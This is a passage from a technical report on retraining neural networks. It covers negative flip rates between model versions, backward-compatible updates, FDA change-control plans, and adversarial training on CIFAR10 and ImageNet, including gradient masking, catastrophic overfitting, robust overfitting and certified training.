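D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how networks can differ so much and still score equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. The two-weight classifier from the start of this report was a small example, since more than one pair of weights fitted its first two inputs.

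Networks that look equivalent on an ordinary test set can behave differently in conditions it does not cover. D'Amour and colleagues showed this by training networks that differed in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, and then giving them stress tests. Some of these tests compared performance across groups within the data, and others used data that differed from the training data in a known way, such as noisy images. The supposedly equivalent networks behaved differently in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

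They distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the data. One network they cite, built to diagnose skin lesions, relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks predicted the label in the training data, so every accurate network would tend to learn them, and retraining with another seed would not help. With underspecification, some runs learn a shortcut and others do not, and ordinary test accuracy does not show which ones did.

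Networks with the same ordinary test accuracy can also differ in how well they resist attack. A network retrained on its failures may do better under attack because of those failures or because that training run happened to find a more robust solution, and testing a single retrained network isn't enough to tell which.

### Counting what breaks

Accuracy hides most of these differences because corrections and new mistakes cancel out. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed reporting the new mistakes separately. Their negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test inputs that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong:

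NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here N is the number of test inputs, yᵢ is the correct label of input xᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an engineer tests a network on the same 10,000 inputs before and after retraining. The retrained network correctly classifies 500 inputs that it previously got wrong, but misclassifies 400 that it previously got right, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 91%.

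| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old network wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 400/10,000, or 4%. The gain of 100 correct answers is the small difference between two much larger numbers, so it is natural to ask whether it could be chance. McNemar's test answers this using only the inputs on which one network was right and the other wrong. If the two networks were equally accurate in general, each of those 900 inputs would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

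χ² = (fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = 100² / 900 ≈ 11.1

If the two networks were equally accurate, a value this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests (p ≈ 0.0009), so the new network is very probably more accurate than the old one on inputs of this kind. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of 10,000 inputs would give much weaker evidence (p ≈ 0.016), because it ignores that both networks were tested on the same inputs.

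But the test compares only two particular networks, so it does not show that the failing inputs caused the gain. It also does not show whether 400 new mistakes are acceptable. Accuracy would have risen by the same amount if retraining had fixed 150 inputs and caused only 50 new mistakes.

A count of 400 may not be unusual. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR10 networks were also about 90% accurate, and any two disagreed on about 1,070 of the 10,000 test images. Up to half of those could be images that the first network got right and the second got wrong. The engineer might have broken about as many inputs by retraining on the old data.

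### Flips in image and language models

Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, twice on the same data from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but the first was right and the second wrong on about 3,200 of the 50,000 test images, a negative flip rate of 6.44%.

They also compared the measured flip rate with the rate expected if the new network's mistakes were unrelated to the old one's, which is the old accuracy multiplied by the new error rate, or 0.6976 × 0.3029 ≈ 21.1%. The measured rate was about 30% of that. The second network was far from a copy of the first, but their mistakes were still strongly related, presumably because some photographs are easy for almost any network and others are hard.

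A more accurate network still misclassifies some inputs that the network it replaced got right, and the share of such inputs is called the negative flip rate. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 reduced the error rate to 25.85%, with a negative flip rate of 4.89%. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker design, with the 152-layer ResNet-152 produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

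In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found the same thing in language models. They took successive versions of several models and used the same procedure to train an adapter for each version. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for a particular task. The tasks included HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

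| Update | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.74% | 72.91% | 10.27% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | HellaSwag | 32.38% | 69.76% | 2.47% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.45% | 33.09% | 8.49% |

On HellaSwag, the Llama update raised accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point, while a tenth of all the answers changed from right to wrong. The GSM8K result is arguably worse, even though its negative flip rate is lower, at 8.49%. Llama 1 solved only 24.45% of the problems, so Llama 2 failed on more than a third of the problems Llama 1 had solved. The negative flip rate can never exceed the old model's accuracy, so it can be low simply because the old model got few answers right.

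These updates changed the underlying model as well as retraining the adapter, so they are better evidence about replacing one language model with another than about retraining one on its failures. Retraining on failures would usually change less.

### Losing robustness on inputs that were safe

The same thing can happen under attack. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a robustness negative flip as an input on which an attack fails against the old network but succeeds against the new one:

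RNFR = (1/N) Σ 1[old(x′ᵢ) = yᵢ and new(x″ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here x′ᵢ is the most damaging version of input i that the attacker can find against the old network, and x″ᵢ is the most damaging version against the new one. The definition therefore requires a separate attack on each network.

Angioni and colleagues compared seven published CIFAR10 networks, all designed to resist attack. They attacked each on 2,000 test images with a version of PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. When they replaced a network with a more robust one, about 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable. In one case, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, a net gain of 18 images, with about 144 becoming safe and about 126 becoming vulnerable.

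The seven networks had different designs and training methods, so these figures may overstate how much changes when an engineer retrains a single network. Some of the flips may also come from the attack. A 50-step attack can miss a weakness in the old network and find a similar one in the new network, which would count as a loss even though the image was never safe. Still, higher robust accuracy does not guarantee that every previously safe image is still safe.

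### When the variation is harmless

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most variation between runs has little effect on a network's overall quality. Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether the highest-scoring networks were better overall, Jordan split the test images into two halves. Networks that scored in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

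Jordan explains this by treating each image as a separate biased coin. One image, for example, was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks should have got both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, and all the results are unrelated in this way, the variance of test accuracy over n images is

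Var = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For Jordan's networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Only the excess, √(0.149² − 0.145²) or about 0.03 points, can reflect real differences in quality. If Jordan could have tested the networks on unlimited images of the same kind, their accuracies would therefore have been almost identical.

The same formula estimates how many answers change. A second run breaks image i if the first run gets it right and the second gets it wrong, which happens with probability εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Averaged over all images, this is n times the variance above, or 10,000 × 0.00145² ≈ 0.021. So any two of Jordan's networks should have a negative flip rate of about 2%, or roughly 210 images, with about as many changing in the other direction. Jordan is therefore describing the same behaviour as Yan and colleagues, in which average accuracy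 stays about the same while individual answers change.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the network. Someone who sorts a new batch of photographs every day will see about the same number of mistakes with either version. But a program that relies on particular answers may stop working after the retraining, and people who have learned which inputs the old version handled well may find that the new one gets some of them wrong.

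Jordan also found two exceptions that matter for retraining. First, real differences between runs were much larger when the test data differed from the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. The second exception was unstable fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, 1,000 times on a small task, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base.

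Jordan did not test the networks on adversarial examples. But these also differ from ordinary training data, so robust accuracy may vary more between runs than clean accuracy does.

### Fine-tuning and compatible updates

Fine-tuned networks usually stay closer to the original than networks trained from scratch, though the advantage varies. Yan and colleagues trained a network on half the ImageNet photographs in each class and then updated it using all of them. Training from scratch gave a negative flip rate of 3.98%. Fine-tuning gave 3.28%, even though the fine-tuned network had a slightly higher error rate. When the update doubled the number of classes, the rates were almost equal, at 8.05% for training from scratch and 7.96% for fine-tuning.

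Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, measured how updating a classifier changed its weights as well as its answers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, to classify short texts, and then updated the classifier with more examples. One method fine-tuned the original RoBERTa again on all the data, while the other continued training the old classifier. In the case they mapped in detail, the restarted classifier was three times as far from the old one in weight space as the continued classifier was.

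Continuing from the old classifier also made a further step possible, which was to average the old and new weights:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

A larger α keeps the result closer to the old classifier. The engineer can choose α after training by trying several values and checking accuracy and flips for each.

| Negative flip rate | Restarted from RoBERTa | Continued from old classifier | Continued, then averaged |
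|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Banking questions | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| News articles | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |

Averaging lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points compared with the unaveraged classifier. It worked because the loss stayed low along the line between the old and continued weights. The loss rose steeply between the old and restarted weights, so a mixture of those two would have been a poor classifier. Schumann and colleagues did not test robustness. Moving a network back towards its old weights might bring back some of the failures that retraining had corrected, so an engineer using this method would have to retest those failures after averaging.

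Another approach is to change the loss. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the old network's scores, and made it six times as large on training images that the old network had classified correctly. This reduced the negative flip rate between two ResNet-18 networks from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose by only 0.2 points. Giving those images more weight in the ordinary loss reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%.

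Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method for language models. When the new adapter got the next word or word fragment wrong during training, they pulled its predictions towards the old model's. Otherwise, they pulled them towards the new model's. For the Llama update on HellaSwag, this cut the flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose by more than six points, which probably accounts for part of the reduction. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one.

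Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied updates that add new classes. A network's margin on an input is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others. New classes add competing scores, which tend to shrink this gap. To counter this, they added a fixed bonus to the new classes' scores during training, so the network had to learn higher scores for the old classes to compensate. Removing the bonus after training left the old classes with wider margins. To avoid hurting performance on the new classes, they also trained the network to imitate both the old network and a separate one trained on all the classes.

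This reduced the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.02% on ImageNet and from 14.04% to 9.26% on CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. When Ricci and colleagues trained only the last layer of a large image network, the rate was still 7.08% without their method and 3.26% with it. So an update can make many correct answers wrong even when most of the weights stay the same. The method may help less with retraining on failures, which does not usually add classes.

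Protecting answers on ordinary images can reduce robustness. Angioni and colleagues took published robust networks and fine-tuned them for 12 epochs on unaltered images, using the penalty designed by Yan and colleagues. In the worst of ten cases, robust accuracy fell from 59.4% to 16.0%. The same update was very successful on ordinary images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 94.7%, and only 1.1% of clean images were negative flips compared with the older network that the update was meant to match.

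Angioni and colleagues then included attacks in the fine-tuning and penalised the loss of robustness on images that had been safe. On average across the ten updates, this reduced negative flips by 1 point and robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points compared with simply switching to the new network. Robust accuracy stayed almost the same. They say the method mitigates the problem but does not completely solve it.

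### How new is a retrained network?

"New model" fairly describes a network retrained from scratch when it refers to individual answers or to behaviour that the training data don't determine. The term is misleading about average accuracy on familiar data, which hardly changes between runs. It also overstates how independent the old and new networks are, since most of the same inputs are easy or hard for both.

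A fine-tuned network is better described as an edited version of the old one, at least on inputs like those used in the fine-tuning. On other inputs, even brief fine-tuning can change its behaviour drastically, as the collapse in robust accuracy showed. The distance between the old and new weights partly indicates how much has changed, but it can't replace testing the behaviour that matters. Preserving old behaviour may even help, since Dong and colleagues found that CIFAR10 networks that kept more of it tended to gain more robustness.

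### What to test again

To find out whether the failing inputs helped, an engineer needs to retrain several networks with them and several without, each from a different seed. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.26 points between runs, as Summers and Dinneen found, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 0.16 points, which is enough to detect a gain of one point but not a gain of 0.2. Robust accuracy may vary more, so the engineer should measure its spread instead of using these figures.

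The runs show whether the retraining method works, but users will receive only one of the networks. The engineer has to compare that network with the old one on each input and count the mistakes it fixes and the new ones it makes. Separate counts for important groups of inputs also help, because a low overall rate of new mistakes can hide a cluster of them in one class. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) suggests comparing the networks' confidence as well as their answers. A network that still gives the right answer, but by a much narrower margin, may get that input wrong after the next update.

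The test should also cover old failures, including those from earlier rounds of retraining, since a later round can undo an earlier correction. Attacks on the new weights should use the same method, budget and number of steps as before, so that the engineer can count the previously safe inputs that have become vulnerable.

Researchers who look inside a network to explain what retraining did also need to account for variation between runs. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a case in which 146 internal features of a language model passed a strict statistical test, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds. The paper also reviews recent claims about how reinforcement learning changes the inside of language models, and finds none that compared the change with ordinary variation between runs.

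### How a regulator handles retraining

Before a manufacturer retrains a network inside a medical device that is already on sale, it normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 describes an alternative for devices that use AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

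The plan first describes the intended modifications, which must be specific enough for the FDA to assess. A modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will collect and separate the training and test data, retrain the network, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the criteria the retrained network must meet. Finally, an impact assessment compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes.

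In effect, the FDA reviews the retraining procedure and its tests in advance instead of reviewing every retrained network. The protection this gives depends heavily on the criteria in the protocol. If a manufacturer set only a minimum average accuracy for a network that detects tumours, an update could meet it while missing tumours that the previous version had found. The manufacturer could guard against this by also limiting negative flips among patients with tumours. If a retrained network fails the criteria, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan. A significant change that the plan does not cover generally needs a new submission.

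## Adversarial training: computing new attacks at every step

Most of the retraining described so far uses failures found on an earlier version of the network. Adversarial training instead computes new attacks on the current network at every training step. It is the most reliable defence known against small adversarial changes to images, but its reliability depends heavily on the quality of the attack used in training.

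### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image instead:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the image x, S contains every change that the threat model allows, and E is the average over images and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. If the inner maximum is low for an image, no allowed change to that image can produce a high loss, whichever attack is used to search for one. A low loss on a stored adversarial example applies only to that one change.

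Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers estimate it with an attack, usually PGD. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each, within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take several PGD steps that raise the loss on each image.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and take one gradient descent step that lowers the loss on them.
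4. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Over 100 epochs on CIFAR10's 50,000 training images, adversarial training computes five million adversarial examples, each against the network's current weights. Adversarial augmentation computes its examples once, against weights that the network no longer has by the end of training.

The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, even though the worst change to an image depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, under suitable conditions, the gradient calculated at the true worst change is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. If the attack has found only a harmless change, the theorem gives no such guarantee, and the update may not improve the worst case at all.

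*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-step attack as common practice for CIFAR10 and estimates that each training step then takes nine times as much computation. Many later methods keep this structure and change the loss. TRADES, for example, adds the loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered versions. The weight given to the penalty controls how much accuracy on unaltered images the trainer gives up for robustness.

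### A moving target

The two-weight classifier used earlier shows why training has to repeat the attack. A positive input again needs a score above zero, but this time an attacker may change each number in the input by up to 0.8. With weights (2, 1), the positive input (1, 0) scores 2. The most damaging attack lowers both numbers by 0.8, which gives (0.2, −0.8) and a score of 2 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4.

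Weights (2, −1) classify that stored point correctly, with a score of 1.2. But the attacker can now raise the second number instead of lowering it. The worst case, at (0.2, 0.8), is still −0.4, so the attacker can still fool the classifier. Weights (3, 0) do better because changing the second number has no effect. The worst case is then 3 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.6, so no permitted change to this input fools the classifier.

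In general, the worst-case score for this input is 0.2·w₁ − 0.8·|w₂|, so minimising the worst-case loss raises the first weight and pushes the second towards zero. Training on the stored point has a different effect. Suppose one engineer adds the stored point (0.2, −0.8) to the weights at every step, as simple gradient descent would, while another calculates the worst point for the current weights each time and adds that.

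| Step | Weights (stored point) | Score on stored point | Worst-case score | Weights (new attacks) | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | −0.4 | −0.4 | (2, 1) | −0.4 |
| 1 | (2.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0.28 | (2.2, 0.2) | 0.28 |
| 2 | (2.4, −0.6) | 0.96 | 0 | (2.4, −0.6) | 0 |
| 3 | (2.6, −1.4) | 1.64 | −0.6 | (2.6, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| 4 | (2.8, −2.2) | 2.32 | −1.2 | (2.8, −0.6) | 0.08 |
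| 5 | (3, −3) | 3 | −1.8 | (3, 0.2) | 0.44 |

The first correction helps both engineers equally. With further corrections, the first engineer's classifier keeps scoring higher on the stored point but becomes easier to fool than it was at the start. The second engineer's classifier avoids this because the attack changes direction whenever the second weight changes sign. Real training on stored examples would rarely overshoot this badly, since the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks once the network classifies an example confidently. But if it did, the network's results on the stored examples would not reveal the problem.

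### The record on CIFAR10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares published networks on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, with each pixel allowed to move by 8/255. These are some of its results:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Larger network, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Same design with extra images, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
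| 50 million artificial images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The rise from zero to 44% is the clearest evidence that training on failures can make a network more robust, because AutoAttack computes new attacks against the finished weights on images the network has not seen. Much of the later progress came from larger networks and more data. The two networks from 2020 have the same design, and the one trained with extra images scores almost nine points higher.

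The 2024 record still stands. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) describes the network that set it as the current state of the art. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that approximates the gradient of the added component. The modification therefore made AutoAttack less effective without making the network more robust.

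### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more computation would close the remaining gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which came from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. The simplest has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines clean and adversarial performance, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited, and it was lower for more realistic images.

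According to the formulas, the network that held the previous record was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, on more images. It reached 71.59%, compared with the old record of 70.69%. A larger network trained on 500 million samples then reached 73.71%.

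They forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as training scales up, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images. They also put human performance at about 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The record network needed a little over 10^21 operations. The forecast is bound to be rough because it extends the data about a billionfold and comes from one dataset and one family of networks. It also assumes today's training methods, so a more efficient method could reach the same accuracy with less computation.

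### When the attack changes the right answer

The expected ceiling may be below 100% because some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had misclassified. The people got about 64% right on average. If they had also classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling predicted by the formulas. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, would have scored 85.31% on the same assumption.

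The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning people could no longer reliably recognise the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had in effect turned the object into a different one. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

All three people belonged to the research team, so the figures are only estimates. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed to fool people. Still, the study casts doubt on the assumption that a picture keeps its label whenever each pixel changes by no more than 8/255. Adversarial training relies on this assumption too. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks computed during training can also produce invalid images, and a network trained on those images learns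 from wrong labels.

### Gradient masking

Adversarial training lowers the loss on whatever images the attack produces. The loss can fall because the network has become robust or because the attack has stopped working. In gradient masking, damaging changes to the image still exist, but the gradient does not lead towards them, so attacks such as PGD miss them.

One defence with this problem was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the most active neurons in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which neurons stay active, so the output can jump, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output at nearby points. On RobustBench, a network with this defence has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard AutoAttack. Repeated runs of the gradient-free Square Attack, together with another run of a PGD variant, lowered this to 7.40%. An adaptive attack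 on a different network with the same defence reduced its robust accuracy to 0.16%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid the problem by replacing this hard selection with a smooth one. Adding the new component to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain is the safer estimate, and the difference between the two gains suggests that the component may work partly by making PGD less effective.

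An evaluator can check for masking by using more attack steps and random starts, and adding an attack that does not need gradients. If the gradient-free attack succeeds on images where PGD fails, the gradients are misleading. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, is a stronger check.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Because the inner attack takes up most of the computation, researchers have tried replacing PGD with FGSM, which takes a single step. In one benchmark, training with PGD took about 3.5 times as long as training with FGSM. But single-step training can suddenly fail. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained networks on CIFAR10 with FGSM at several budgets and tested each network at the budget used to train it.

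| Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% |
| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% |

At 8/255, the networks classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It also happens when training starts from existing weights. When researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet network with FGSM for 15 epochs, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 25.86% at a budget of 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255, while clean accuracy was practically the same.

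The collapse is easy to miss because the network continues to resist the attack used in training. Pan (2026) recorded it in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* by saving the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches. Between two saved checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step PGD test was misleading because it showed robust accuracy rising to 86%.

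Pan also compared the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks, using a measure that is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The measure fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse. The training itself had produced gradient masking, so FGSM no longer found damaging changes and the network was in effect training on clean images.

To find out why training did not correct the problem, Pan kept a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Pan then tested mixtures of the averaged and collapsed weights. From the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Gradient descent responds only to the training loss, so it did almost nothing to move the weights back.

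Mehouachi and Jabari looked at the gradient for the image instead. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even if the loss hardly depends on most of them. They measured how evenly the gradient g is spread across the pixels with

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g and ‖g‖₂ is its length. For four pixels with gradient (1, 1, 1, 1), PR₁ is 16/4 = 4, the highest possible value. For (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it is about 1.06, because nearly all the gradient is in one pixel. PR₁ fell sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. Their remedy changes pixels with small gradients by less whenever the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. This prevented the collapse at 8/255 and gave a robust accuracy of 42.43%, which supports their explanation. It is compatible with Pan's, since one describes what happens to the attack and the other why the weights do not recover.

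### Making single-step training work

Other remedies start the attack from a random point or penalise differences between the network's outputs on the original image and the attacked one. GradAlign, a method from 2020, penalises networks whose gradients change direction near an image. The benchmark tests such methods on CIFAR10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training time relative to FGSM |
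|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 0.95 |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| Mehouachi and Jabari | 46.77% | 1.02 |
| The same with a noisy start and an output penalty | 49.62% | 1.42 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 3.48 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 3.52 |

FGSM scores well above zero here because the benchmark tests the version of each network that did best on separate validation images, and that version can come from before a collapse. A random start does not reliably prevent collapse. Its results had a standard deviation of 5.33 points across runs, and in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments at the same budget, it scored 35.77% under AutoAttack in one comparison and 0.00% under PGD in another.

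The best single-step methods come within a point of PGD with averaged weights in less than half the time. Plain PGD is a less suitable comparison for Mehouachi and Jabari's method because their runs could also use averaged weights.

Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this rule to a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the rule, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%. But the rule triggered a reset in only one of those runs, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing also matters, because raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset in that run by one epoch, and robust accuracy ended at 7.94%. The rule does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training,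 because there the running average loses its robustness too.

### Robust overfitting

Robustness can also decline when the training attack works properly. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this in 2020 as robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on test images it peaks partway through training and then gradually falls. This happens with both PGD and FGSM training.

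Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced the decline to the hardest training images. They ranked CIFAR10's training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, and followed the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. At epoch 100 they reduced the step size, a standard way to refine the weights late in training. Robust accuracy then began to rise on the hardest images and fall rapidly on the test images. Accuracy on the easiest images did not change. The network seemed to be memorising the hard images without learning anything that applied to new ones.

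Attacks make this worse because they increase the influence of hard images on the weights. In a simple classifier with the cross-entropy loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. If an attack lowers every image's score by 1, then 1 − p rises from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy image with a score of 4, and from 0.38 to 0.62 for a hard image with a score of 0.5.

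Lee and Chung tested whether networks fail on the same images in every run. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods and ten seeds per method, and evaluated each at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. For a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the number was 1,559. A larger network can learn to classify most of these images robustly, so most are not simply mislabelled or meaningless.

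They then built training sets with different shares of these "unlearnable" images. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew with the share. They also reconstructed images from the internal features of a ResNet-18. The reconstructions kept recognisable content for images that all 60 networks had classified correctly under attack, but were noise or distorted shapes for the unlearnable images. This suggests that the network could not extract robust features matching the correct labels of the unlearnable images.

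Their mathematical model suggests how the unlearnable images cause robust overfitting. The modelled network is too small to represent the useful feature in some of its training images. Once it has learned the other images, they stop affecting the weights. The remaining gradient comes from the unlearnable images, which the network can fit only by memorising random details. An attacker can then use these details to cause errors on new images. The proof covers a simplified two-layer network, but networks trained on CIFAR10 behaved similarly.

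The worst failures may therefore not be the best training material. A given network may be unable to learn to correct some persistent failures, and continuing to train on them can make it less robust on other inputs.

The simplest remedy is to stop early, keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images. Averaging the weights over training also helps, and in the benchmark it raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by six points. Lee and colleagues improved robustness by removing hard images from the training set, but they could not find a reliable way to decide how many to remove, so they kept the hard images and softened their labels. The network is then trained to give less confident answers on these images, which reduces the pressure to memorise them.

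Another method, adversarial distillation, trains a network to imitate the probabilities given by an existing robust network, called the teacher. A less robust teacher sometimes works better. Lee and Chung compared two teachers, one with 66.10% robust accuracy and another with only 57.71% that was much less confident on the unlearnable images. Across five training methods, networks trained with the more robust teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, and finished at 40.68% under AutoAttack. Networks trained with the less robust teacher lost 0.53 points and finished at 50.59%.

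### Certified training

An attack can only underestimate the inner maximum. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on it. A low enough bound for an image proves that no permitted change can alter the network's answer.

Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant is one way to obtain such a proof. Suppose that no score can change by more than 2 for each unit of distance the image moves, and that the correct class leads by 1. The leading score can fall by 2 per unit while another rises by 2, so the lead shrinks by at most 4 per unit, and the correct class stays ahead under any change shorter than 0.25. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) notes that tight Lipschitz constants are difficult to calculate for deep networks, so researchers often rely on looser bounds. A loose bound can fail to certify an image even when no damaging change exists.

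RobustBench includes a small certified network from 2020, tested at the same budget of 8/255. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of CIFAR10's test images correctly under every permitted change, and AutoAttack left 32.64% correct. Its true robust accuracy must therefore lie between those figures, which are 0.4 points apart. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

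## What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

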